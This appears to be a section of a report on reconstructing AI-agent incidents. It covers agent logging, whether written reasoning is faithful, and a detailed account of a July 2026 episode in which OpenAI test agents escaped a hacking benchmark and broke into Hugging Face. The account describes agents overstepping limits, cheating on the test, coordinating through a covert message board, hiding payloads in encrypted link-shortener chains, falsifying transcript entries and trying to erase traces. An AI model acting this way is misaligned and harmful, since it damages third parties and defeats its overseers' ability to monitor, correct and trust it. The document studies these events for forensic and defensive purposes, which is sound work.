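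A single missing detail can matter more than either average suggests. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a detail missing from all the relevant entries, nobody can determine from the record whether the agent obeyed it. For example, if OpenClaw had to ask for approval before deleting files and the record had no field for approvals, recording every tool call in full would not show whether it had asked.

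They don't report ACR or RF for any real system. They scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems. In 64% of these, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. This is at best indirect evidence about logging, since a project can have insecure tools and excellent logs. They also compared eleven earlier tools and frameworks against five requirements: recording actions, recording stages such as retries and approvals, allowing rules to be checked, identifying who was responsible, and protecting the record from tampering. None met all five, and only two had any tamper-evident protection.

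More encouragingly, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a digitally signed entry added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. A model usually takes seconds to reply, so operators have little reason to object to the delay. Nian and colleagues built both the scanner and this program themselves, and they acknowledge that they have not fully audited a working system.

### Structured reasoning records

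A transcript may contain pages of reasoning in no fixed format. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes an Agent Execution Record, in which the agent fills in the same fields at every step. In the paper's example, an agent investigates a database that users can't reach. At one step, it writes that it intends to find the failing machine and calls a tool that tests each one. It observes that the third has stopped accepting connections and infers that it should change its plan. Its final verdict lists the steps that support it and the explanations the agent has ruled out.

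Vispute and Kadam argue that investigators can't reliably reconstruct these reasons later. One agent might test the machines because it is working down a list, and another because it recognised an error code, yet both would make the same tool call. This is a good argument for asking the agent at the time, but it also means no outside record could show whether the agent's stated reason was true.

The actions are easier to check. Vispute and Kadam propose three recorders that work independently of the agent:

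- a go-between that copies each request to the agent's tool servers and each reply
- a hook in the command shell that logs each command before it runs
- a monitor that logs when files appear, change or disappear

The independent loggers write to a directory on the host that the agent can read but not change, so the logs would survive the container. Another program then compares the logs with the agent's account and looks for invented actions, omitted actions and wrong details. It should catch, for example, an agent that reports searching the Montreal region when its request specified Ashburn. The program produces a "fidelity score" between 0 and 1. Unlike RF, this score measures agreement between two records. The logs would also help with ACR because they give a separate count of actions.

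The shell hook is probably the weakest of the three. Vispute and Kadam say the agent can't disable it, but a command can normally remove this type of hook. The removal should still appear in the log. A Python script can also start other programs without using the shell.

Vispute and Kadam have yet to do almost all of their evaluation, so their work does not yet show how often an agent's account is wrong. So far they have a preliminary deployment on an agent that diagnoses faults, and a storage estimate for an invented ten-step investigation. In that estimate, their records take up 25 to 130 KB, compared with about 560 KB for repeated snapshots of the agent's state. They plan to measure storage for 100 real investigations, ask experts to rate the stated intent in 50 steps, compare agents' accounts with the independent logs, and replay 50 incidents with a different prompt.

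### Written reasoning as evidence

Suppose the agent that deleted the furniture shop's invoices had written, "The note says these are copies, so I can remove them." An investigator would be tempted to accept that explanation and end the inquiry.

The reasoning text that OpenClaw records may not be the model's own reasoning. As with Codex, the providers of models such as Claude and Gemini return only a summary and an encrypted version of the original to OpenClaw. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash comprehensive, but could not compare them with the original.

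Even a complete record of a model's reasoning can omit the real cause of its action. In a common experiment, researchers put a hint in a question and see whether the model follows it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites several studies in which models often followed the hint without mentioning it. If the invoice agent's reasoning never mentioned the note, that would be poor evidence that the note had no effect.

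Models can also settle on an answer before they finish explaining it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the written reasoning of nine open-weight models with internal signs of when each had settled on its answer. The two often didn't match, most commonly because the model kept writing after it had settled. An agent might therefore write a paragraph weighing whether to delete the invoices after it has already decided. The study used fairly small models and benchmark questions, so its results may not apply to a large model doing a long task with tools.

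However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An agent breaking into a network over hundreds of steps probably has to keep track of addresses and failed attempts by writing them down. It can decide to delete a folder without such notes, so its reasoning about that decision is less trustworthy. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness depends on the model and the task, so an investigator can't assume that a result for one model applies to another.

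A model's written reasoning can also be faithful but wrong. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates whether a model relied on its written steps from whether those steps are valid. For example, the invoice agent may have relied on the note even though the note was years out of date. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) addresses the opposite problem. It uses grade-school maths to argue that if correct answers often come with invalid steps, the steps are weak evidence of how the model reached those answers.

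Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards is unlikely to help. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models don't acknowledge the influence of reasoning that affected their output. It also cites a 2025 study in which models trained with a monitor reading their reasoning could misbehave while writing reasoning that looked harmless. An investigator should therefore find out whether the developer trained the model with such a monitor.

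The sentence about the note is still useful. If it comes before the deletion in the transcript, and the note's wording appears nowhere else, it shows that the note reached the model. It also gives the investigator a specific explanation to test in re-runs.

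## Hugging Face, July 2026: reconstruction by the victim and by outsiders

The victim of an attack by an agent usually has to start investigating without a transcript, because the operator has it. When Hugging Face found an intruder in its production systems in July 2026, it did not know which model was behind the attack or who was running it.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The test used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit flaws in software. The agents got out of the test environment, took control of an outside machine, and used it to break into Hugging Face through the service that processes datasets, apparently to look for the solutions to the test. They collected credentials, reached several internal clusters and gained permission to change source code before Hugging Face cut them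 off on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. The fullest account from the victim's side is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline from 27 July.

### Logs from someone else's machine

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze, gives the count for each day.

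| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment, setting up communications |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |
| Total | 17,613 | |

On the busiest day the agents averaged more than five actions a minute.

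Hugging Face's monitoring could not have recorded everything in this table, because the agents were not yet inside its production systems on the first two days. The main source was a set of logs on the outside machine. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints the timeline summary, in which Hugging Face says it retrieved "some of the agent logs" from that machine while working to stop the intrusion. An unknown third party had set up the machine through the hosting company Modal to run and score code for a different benchmark, and had left it open to the internet.

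The agent probably left so much on other people's computers partly because it had nowhere else to keep things. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reprints a passage in which Hugging Face notes that each short-lived environment "started from scratch", so the agent had to rebuild its tools and find its communication channels again every time. Anything it wanted to reuse had to be stored somewhere more durable. Deleting sandboxes normally destroys evidence, but here the deletions seem to have led the agent to leave copies on other people's computers, where investigators could reach them.

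Timing also affected what could be reconstructed. Hugging Face cut off the agents about two and a half days after they entered its infrastructure. According to noze, several of its security tools had raised signals, but nobody gave them enough weight or combined them in time. The response was slow for an intruder taking five actions a minute, but the detection delay was still very short, so the outside machine was still there. If Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion a month later, as the furniture shop noticed its missing salary files, the machine's owner might well have deleted it.

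Hugging Face then matched the logs to shell commands and to answers the agents had submitted to the test. It also compared the logs with its own platform's records from the pods, the API (the interface through which programs use the site) and the machines that process datasets. Suppose the outside log shows an agent sending a request at 14:20:05. If the API log shows the same request a second later, and a pod's log shows a new program starting just after that, the three entries support each other and together describe what one action did.

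The comparison is also the best defence against a false log. The agents had full administrator rights on the outside machine, so they could have edited or deleted anything there, but they could not as easily change the API's record of the same request. The comparison works only for actions that reached Hugging Face. The first two days account for 4,914 of the actions (28%), and the outside logs may have been Hugging Face's only record of most of these.

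Hugging Face retrieved only some of the logs, so 17,613 is a minimum, and the share of logs it retrieved is unknown. The logs also made it hard to tell one run from another. Hugging Face's account describes "the agent" in the singular, but Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that later investigated the agents' messages and reasoning, found that about 700 agents took part. Because they worked through one machine, their activity looked to Hugging Face much like that of a single, very busy agent.

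### Turning the logs into a timeline

Much of the material in the logs was unreadable because the agents had split up and encrypted what they sent. Hugging Face decoded most of it. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets that turned up after decoding. Hugging Face also began replacing secrets more broadly, a sensible precaution when some of the material is still unreadable.

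Investigators can use a list of exposed credentials to decide where else to look, as well as what to replace, because each credential opens certain systems. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents read one stored object containing 136 keys, and that Hugging Face's controls refused another 84 operations on its stores of credentials and keys. An investigator would want to search the logs for all 136 keys, including any the agents never used.

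Hugging Face grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, an average of 2.8 actions each. That is still far too many to read, and Hugging Face's interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, condenses them into nine phases and two stages, one before the agents entered Hugging Face and one after. The phases are easy to follow, but they make the attack look more orderly than it was. Most of the actions "went nowhere", in Hugging Face's words, and investigators found the successful path only afterwards, by discarding thousands of failed attempts.

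Investigators need small details in the record to tell which actions had a real effect. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told *Fortune* that the agent had marked every destructive request to the cloud provider as a dry run, which tells the provider only to simulate the request. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, cites the remark as evidence that the agent was behaving cautiously. If the log had kept the names of the requests but dropped their arguments, they would have looked like real attempts to destroy things, and an investigator could easily have reported damage that never happened.

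Failed attempts can also be misread as decoys. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face wrote that its analysis had separated genuine impact from "decoy activity", which suggests an intruder trying to distract the defenders. The later timeline puts more emphasis on the volume of activity, describing how the agent tested many paths and returned to old ones. If 700 agents are each trying their own ideas, most of what they do will look pointless to someone who thinks there is only one agent. Some of the apparent decoys may have been other agents' failed attempts.

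Hugging Face ran AI agents over the log to build the timeline, find signs of compromise and list the credentials, which people could not have done by hand in the time available. It says that this took hours instead of days. That presumably describes the first pass, since the technical timeline came out two weeks after the attack ended. An AI model can misread a command or connect two unrelated events, so a person needs to check each important finding against the original log entries.

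### When the models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with leading commercial models but had to give up. The work required sending the models large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The 16 July disclosure didn't name the models, but the later timeline did. Forlini identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part" of the work.

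The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. It was made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face ran a compressed version on its own machines to decode the agents' material and to build the interface for reading the results. The logs were full of working credentials, and running the model in-house also meant that none of them had to leave the company.

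The refusals are hard to avoid entirely because a request to explain attack code looks the same whether it comes from the victim or from someone who wants to reuse the code. Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models. It recommended that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Four days after the disclosure, Boudier (2026) published a guide to doing so, *Be Ready Before the Attack*, on Hugging Face's site.

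Hugging Face hosts AI models as its business, so it had the staff and hardware to change course during an emergency. The delivery company in the earlier examples would have found this much harder. For a firm like that, getting access to a model through an outside forensic specialist is probably more realistic than running one. A provider could also approve known investigators in advance.

### What the agents did not touch

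On 16 July Hugging Face was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. By 27 July it had concluded that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym, and that the only customer records they read were technical data about searches on the server that handles datasets. Hugging Face also reported that the agents had read an internal database but had not written to it or copied it in bulk, and that they had made no unauthorised changes to source code or published software.

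These findings need different kinds of evidence. A file that an intruder changed can be compared with an older copy, but reading a file normally leaves it unchanged, so only a log can show whether it was read. The table lists the records that would support each finding and how the finding could still be wrong. Hugging Face used some of these records. The weak points in the table come from analyzing the method in general.

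| Finding | Records that would support it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| No customer content accessed beyond five datasets | A log of every read from storage, covering every exposed credential | Reads through an internal service may appear under the service's own name |
| No bulk copying of the database | A log of queries, or network flow logs | Flow logs can miss a small copy |
| No writing to the database | A log of writes, or comparison with a backup | Machines that nobody examined |
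| No unauthorised change to source code | The history of each repository and the hosting service's audit log | An intruder with enough access may be able to rewrite the history |
| No change to published software | Digests (short codes computed from a file's contents) from before the attack | Digests stored where the intruder could also change them |

The finding about published software is the strongest, because noze reports that the software matched its expected digests, and changing a file without changing its digest is practically impossible. This check was necessary because the agents had permission to change source code. Hugging Face also reviewed commits, branches and automated workflows and found nothing unauthorised.

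The finding that the database was not copied in bulk is based on network flow logs, which omit the contents of the traffic. These logs can show that nobody copied out a 500 GB database, but a list of 20,000 email addresses, at about 30 bytes each, is only 600 KB and would hardly stand out. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also notes that a lack of bulk copying in the logs under review doesn't mean that no data left, and that the finding covers only the machines Hugging Face examined.

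Establishing which customer content the agents read depends on whether Hugging Face had a complete log of reads during those two and a half days. The agents held many valid credentials, so searching for suspicious logins would not be enough. An investigator would have to account for everything opened with each credential on the list, including reads that looked like the normal work of a Hugging Face service. The agents' own logs help by providing a separate record of what the agents requested and received. But the retrieved logs were incomplete, so a missing entry is only weak evidence that a read did not happen.

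The response could also have removed evidence. Hugging Face rebuilt the machines the agents had taken over, which was the right way to remove the agents, but rebuilding would have erased anything on the old disks that nobody had copied first, as happens when an autoscaler deletes a node.

Hugging Face revised its wording as it learned more. It first wrote that the five datasets contained the solutions to the test. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a 30 July edit said instead that the datasets' names and files suggested a connection. Another correction distinguished the whole campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, from the two and a half days inside Hugging Face. That difference affects which days of logs an investigator has to search. The corrections were dated, so readers could see which claims had become weaker.

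### Working out whose agent it was

The models behind the intrusion were OpenAI's own, one of them unreleased, running in a test where OpenAI had deliberately reduced their refusals. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it did not know which model was involved, though it thought the intruder was using a program built for security research. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or an open-weight one without restrictions, but both guesses were wrong.

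The logs didn't settle this, partly because a shell command looks the same whichever model wrote it. The outside machine also belonged to a third party, the traffic passed through ordinary public websites, and the agents used other people's credentials. Tracing the connection back would have meant asking one company after another for records, and getting a court order for any that refused. The submitted test answers suggested that someone was running a benchmark, but many organisations test their agents that way.

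The link came from OpenAI's side. OpenAI described the sequence in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, and Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists the dates:

- On 16 July, after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI got in touch, apparently to ask whether it was among those affected.
- On 19 July OpenAI identified an attack on its own internal systems, connected it to its hacking tests and began revoking the credentials involved.
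- On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke some Hugging Face credentials that it had found during this investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, because the intruder had used them.

The matching credentials were strong evidence because a credential is a long random string, and two unrelated investigations would not find the same ones by chance. They linked the two investigations just as access key IDs connected the delivery company's logs to the shop's. The match took very little analysis once the two companies were talking, but it came a week after the attack had ended, and only because OpenAI had found the credentials and asked about them. Otherwise, Hugging Face might have waited much longer for an answer.

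Hugging Face knew who had operated the agents but did not have the operator's records. On 27 July its chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. At the time, OpenAI had promised a technical report but had not publicly agreed to release the traces (Ticong, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*). Hugging Face was better off than most victims because it had some of the agents' logs, but it lacked the prompts and the reasoning. It therefore qualified its explanation of the motive, that the agent was trying to cheat on a test, with the words "as far as we were able to infer".

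### Copies on public websites

Outsiders could collect some of the evidence because the agents had stored tools and stolen files in public repositories on Hugging Face's own site. HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, noticed two of these repositories during the attack. *Dead Drops in Public* (HiddenLayer, 2026) reports that the company's monitoring software listed 544 objects in the two repositories and retrieved 510. Hugging Face had also automatically sent the repositories' files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where researchers with a subscription could still get copies.

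The files cover 8 hours and 36 minutes, from the afternoon of 11 July to the early hours of 12 July. That is about 8% of the campaign, though it includes much of the busiest day. The files included working credentials, one of which expired that night, and a database credential with no expiry date. HiddenLayer also found a program that searched a whole cluster for terms connected with the benchmark, which fits the explanation that the agents wanted the solutions. But many of the other tools had no obvious connection with a test. HiddenLayer concluded that nothing in the files distinguished them from those of an attacker with much broader aims, so an investigator with only these files could have argued convincingly that the motive was espionage.

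HiddenLayer also found the attack puzzlingly wasteful. The agents had written the same login procedure at least three times and used one exploit on six identical pods within six minutes. HiddenLayer suggested several reasons, including short memory, sandboxes that reset, and many copies of the model working in parallel, but said it could not choose between them without the agents' own logs. Given Redwood Research's count of 700 agents, parallel copies probably explain much of the repetition. HiddenLayer was right to leave the question open, since its files showed the results of the work but not who had done it.

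Much of HiddenLayer's material is still encrypted, and none of it shows the original break-in. HiddenLayer is confident about where the files came from because it collected them itself, but acknowledges that examining them can't independently prove their origin.

### Swarm traces

The largest outside reconstruction, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, appeared on 25 September 2026, more than two months after the attack. Eight people wrote it, including three from the start-up Parse and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI. They had no access to OpenAI's or Hugging Face's systems.

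On 11 September the three from Parse learned that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product in June. They searched public tools that scan web addresses, where they thought the agents might have left traces, and found a scan of about a dozen links from a link-shortening service. Each link led to a fragment of encoded text and the identifier of the next link. They put the fragments in order and decoded them, which produced a program that scanned Hugging Face's internal network. Another chain of links mentioned an internal OpenAI server.

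They then scanned millions of addresses to collect the service's links from the period of the attack, and wrote software to follow the chains. Over two weeks they decoded more than 80,000 payloads, the pieces of program text that the agents had prepared to run. The agents had used hundreds of encoding formats, and some payloads could be read only with keys found in other chains. Saving a few interesting links and letting the rest disappear would have lost those keys.

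The payloads refer to Hugging Face's internal systems and the links date from the right days, which suggests that the payloads came from this attack, but a forger with inside knowledge could have produced something similar. Hugging Face provided stronger evidence. After *Swarm traces* notified it on 21 September, the company confirmed that the payloads matched ones from its own investigation and that it had already revoked the credentials in them. Someone who had only read the public reports could not have produced that match.

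Hugging Face knew the agents had used link shorteners but did not know about this list of addresses. It said the payloads were duplicates of ones it already had. So the discovery seems to have revealed a great deal about the contents to the public, but little that was new to Hugging Face. It also supports Hugging Face's claim to have recovered a large part of the agents' material, since a separate search of a different source found the same payloads.

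If the payload that refers to OpenAI's server was also among the duplicates, Hugging Face may have had a clue to the operator's identity in July, before OpenAI came forward. It may not have decoded the payload by then, or the server's name may not have been recognisable to an outsider. Searching the decoded material for the names of other organisations would take little effort for any victim who doesn't know whose agent it is facing.

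The 80,000 payloads can't be added to Hugging Face's count of 17,613 actions. A payload shows that an agent prepared a program, but not whether the program ran, where it ran or whether it worked. One action may also have needed several versions of a payload. To learn what a payload did, an investigator has to find its effects in another record, such as Hugging Face's platform logs, which outsiders don't have.

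Swarm traces reports that agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack (its workplace chat service) for information about their test, continued after a warning that the data was sensitive, and tried to remove traces of their work. The Slack finding doesn't contradict what Hugging Face said about customers' data, but staff discuss customers in chat, so a full check would have to include Slack's own access logs. Because the agents tried to remove traces, there is reason to be cautious about gaps in the logs from the outside machine.

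One agent labelled a collection of server resources and credentials "LOOT". Hackers and security testers commonly use the word for whatever they collect, and it would have appeared often in the model's training data. The label shows that the agent had sorted these items as worth keeping, but it is weak evidence of criminal intent or any other motive.

The public dataset is preliminary and omits credentials, personal information, details of Hugging Face's infrastructure and, at the company's request, user and repository names. It also omits the names of the link-shortening services and any material its makers could not decode. These precautions are reasonable, but they mean that other researchers can check how the agents wrote their programs more easily than they can check which systems the programs targeted.

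The links, which contained credentials, stayed online for more than two months because nobody responsible for the services knew what the links were. The sandboxes that produced them had lasted only minutes. A free link shortener gave the public a better record of the attack than any of the machines involved, though its owner could have deleted the links at any time. Whoever finds such a collection should copy all of it, including the parts that can't yet be read, before asking the service to take it down.

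## OpenAI, July 2026: reconstruction from transcripts and agent messages

Hugging Face recovered many of the agents' commands, but the prompts and most of the written reasoning were on OpenAI's computers. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine this material: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke to nine of its researchers, and published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

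The reconstruction showed that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The messages survived because the agents left them outside their sandboxes. Each sandbox could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network. Agents discovered they could create directories in its cache and used the directory names as messages. The researchers could therefore compare this message board with the transcripts of the agents that used it. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they relied on OpenAI's staff to extract the data they requested.

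### From 20 million entries to 70,000 messages

On 20 July, OpenAI copied the relevant part of the cache, about 20 million files and directories. The agents almost always began their messages with "zz", so the researchers kept the 1.2 million entries that started that way. Most of these were pieces of files. A directory name can hold only a short text, so an agent sharing a program had to encode it and split it across many names. The researchers grouped the pieces into 5,855 files, which used 1,048,169 entries, an average of 179 each. They decoded about three quarters of the files in full. About 63,000 other entries were individual messages. Some 82,000 entries remain unclassified, and METR thinks they contain a few hundred more files and a few thousand more messages.

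Filtering by "zz" would miss any message that began differently. With help from an OpenAI researcher, the team examined a sample of the other 18.8 million entries and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication, though over 90% of the sample came from agents trying to cheat on their tasks, for example by using Artifactory to reach outside websites. Those entries are a large record of the agents' actions, but the researchers hardly used them.

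The agents also left messages in other parts of Artifactory and shared some files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board contains at least 95% of the messages that went through Artifactory. METR considers this plausible but didn't check it carefully.

The researchers' software counted about 110,000 distinct messages in the transcripts, far more than were on the board. The count probably included many messages that agents tried and failed to post. Transcripts include failed attempts as well as successful ones, so an investigator who counts actions from transcripts alone can easily overstate what happened.

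### A selection that was too narrow

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. It had chosen them by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a sensible way to find the agents behind a break-in, but it misses steps that nobody has recognised yet and agents that read about the attack and did something else. Nobody could therefore use the set to work out what share of agents joined in.

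The researchers tested the selection of transcripts by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they found the transcripts for only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack, and found transcripts for 25% of those. The sampling error on 300 messages is about five percentage points either way, so the selection was missing most of the attack.

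METR had proposed a broader set on 3 August, but said it could continue with the existing data if its report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue because collecting everything would take much longer. After its own test confirmed the problem, OpenAI assembled a new set for the third visit using a much simpler rule. It included every run of the hacking test between 7 and 13 July whose transcript contained the message board's address. This added 1,196 transcripts, bringing the researchers' total to about 1,300.

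The new rule selected agents that had come across the board, regardless of what they did next. This let the researchers calculate that, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. On the first two visits, they had misread "PHASEONE" in the messages as a stage of some project. They now recognized it as part of the name of an agent that had been handing out work to hundreds of others.

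OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the new set still excluded those that never found the board. An investigator who wants to know why some agents went looking for help needs to compare them with the others, and OpenAI had results for all of them. According to its technical report, published the same day as METR's, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This is strong evidence that impossible tasks led agents to the board.

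### Tracing 100 messages

On the third visit the researchers drew another 100 messages, all from 7 to 13 July, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 of them. For another six it identified the agent that wrote the message but not the action, and for one it found neither.

Most of the six have an explanation. Three messages appeared on the board after their author's transcript had ended, and two came from periods missing because the agent's container had been reset. The detailed breakdown in METR's report adds up to 101 messages, perhaps because one of the three late messages came from a background script and the researchers counted it twice.

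METR estimates that agents in its dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Both figures have considerable uncertainty because they are based on a sample of 100.

Suppose agents outside the dataset had really written 5.45% of the messages. The chance that a random sample of 100 would include at most one of theirs is

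0.9455¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.0545 × 0.9455⁹⁹ ≈ 0.025

or about one in 40. That is the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the sample reasonably well. The same method gives the other limits in this table.

| What the dataset includes | Result in the sample | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that wrote the message | 99 of 100 | 94.6% to nearly 100% |
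| The agent, counting only clear matches | 95 of 100 | 88.7% to 98.4% |
| The exact action | 93 of 100 | 86.1% to 97.1% |

"Well over 95%" is a fair best estimate, but the sample alone can't rule out a slightly lower figure. The middle row excludes matches that METR describes only as likely. For actions, the true share could be as low as 86%. With 1,000 messages and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between about 91% and 95%. OpenAI's earlier test of 2,000 messages suggests that a sample of 1,000 was practical.

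These intervals assume that the AI agent matched the messages correctly. The test covers only what agents wrote on the board. If an agent ran 50 commands on Hugging Face's servers and posted one message about them, the test can show that the message is in the transcripts but reveals little about the commands. Agents that posted often are more likely to appear in the sample than agents that mostly read.

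Both datasets came from OpenAI, so the test would not detect a run that was missing from both. The researchers found no sign of a missing run, and OpenAI had little to gain from withholding one after handing over so much else. If an operator were less cooperative, investigators could start from records it never controlled. For example, they could sample 100 of the 17,613 actions that Hugging Face recovered and look for them in the operator's transcripts.

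### Resets and early endings

A container reset returned an agent to an earlier state, erasing its recent memory and the matching part of its transcript, but its posts stayed on the message board. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it was seeing messages from itself that it didn't remember sending. Without the board, neither the agent nor the researchers would have had much reason to suspect that anything was missing.

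The researchers also estimated the loss from the timing and length of the resets. They first calculated that agents had lost 7.5% of their running time after finding the board, then lowered this to 3% or 4% of activity. OpenAI removed the reasons for the correction from the published version, so readers can't check it. The lower figure roughly agrees with the two messages in 100 from the tracing test.

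An unknown number of transcripts end too early. The three late messages appeared 30 minutes, two hours and three and a half hours after the sending agents' transcripts ended. The last came from the background script, so the container was still running. The agent was probably still running too, though a container can outlast the agent that used it.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, for reasons that remain unexplained. All eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that morning. The researchers suspect that something outside the agents shut them down, but they didn't examine the ends of the transcripts to confirm it. OpenAI's technical report doesn't mention the event. A control-plane log from the system that ran the containers would probably show what stopped them.

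### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not add them with the time and computing power available. This was a serious problem for an investigation of 1,200 agents, because without the times of individual actions nobody can tell which agent discovered something and which copied it.

The researchers used moments when an agent happened to see the time, such as by running a command that prints the date or receiving a dated reply from a website. They estimated the times in between by counting entries. If an agent's 200th entry shows 14:00 and its 300th shows 14:10, they would place the 250th at 14:05. This assumes every entry takes equally long. If one slow command at entry 210 took eight of those ten minutes, the true time of entry 250 would be about 14:09.

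Many of the known times came from websites that the agents weren't supposed to reach. Fewer times would be known if the agents had been properly isolated, so operators can't rely on this method as a substitute for recording the time of each action.

To test the method, the researchers hid known times one by one and estimated each from the others. Across about 139,000 cases, half the estimates were within 12 seconds, 90% were within about a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, so the hidden time was usually close to others. The worst estimate, made where known times were sparse, was about nine hours off.

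OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of them, the transcript showed a time, which was right to within seconds. The other ten fell between known times, and their estimated times were right to within a few minutes. Even if 26% of all such estimates were off by more than that, all ten in a sample would be this accurate about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The method is reliable enough to show when hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face, but much less reliable for deciding which of two agents acted first if their actions were a minute apart. METR found one apparent case of tampering that seemed to predate the message board, and it suspects an error in the order, the time or the classification.

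### Who could have altered the evidence

About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries that the agents had made as experiments. METR looked for larger or subtler falsification and found none. It acknowledges that a good enough falsification would not be visible in a transcript, but argues that agents capable of one would first have left some half-successful attempts. That argument is reasonable, and the message board provided a partial check, since any message that a transcript shows an agent posting should also be on the board.

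The agents might also have altered the board. In their searches, the researchers found attempts to delete or edit messages, but no successful ones. METR notes that agents had gained control of the machines running Artifactory by 19 July, one day before OpenAI made its copy. But according to OpenAI's table of events, at 08:46 on 13 July agents forged an administrator credential that Artifactory accepted. They might have been able to change the board for almost a week, and the researchers' transcripts cover only the first day of that period. Large changes are unlikely, because agents had little reason to delete messages that were useful to them.

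OpenAI's own staff also removed evidence. In early July, before the attack, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. Willison's timeline of OpenAI's Black Hat talk says OpenAI then deleted the messages. OpenAI told the researchers that switching to a fresh installation on 6 July had erased them. But OpenAI's technical report says staff took the old installation offline on 5 July and preserved its storage. The same report dates a message on the old board to 17:06 on 12 May. The clean-up probably removed the messages from the running service but left OpenAI with a copy, or at least logs.

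The researchers saw only one transcript from before the switch and none of the old messages from the ten days leading up to it. OpenAI assured them that nothing critical was missing from that period. They could not check this, even though the old messages may still exist.

A second clean-up followed when OpenAI discovered the intrusion into its own systems. According to OpenAI, during the first hours of 20 July responders shut down six pods that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also reinstalled the machines known to be compromised. As with the machines that Hugging Face rebuilt, this may have destroyed evidence, since the report doesn't mention copying the disks first.

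OpenAI preserved files that agents had stored with an outside company, including the credentials that linked its investigation to Hugging Face's. Hugging Face said that the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server had appeared in its own investigation, so Hugging Face's records contained a direct clue to the operator.

The table of events also shows that pods and storage volumes created by agents were deleted at 17:11 on 19 July, before OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. The agents may have been removing their own traces, but the table doesn't show who or what made the deletions.

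### Analysts from the same family

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the pieces of words a model processes). Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain roughly a billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to finish.

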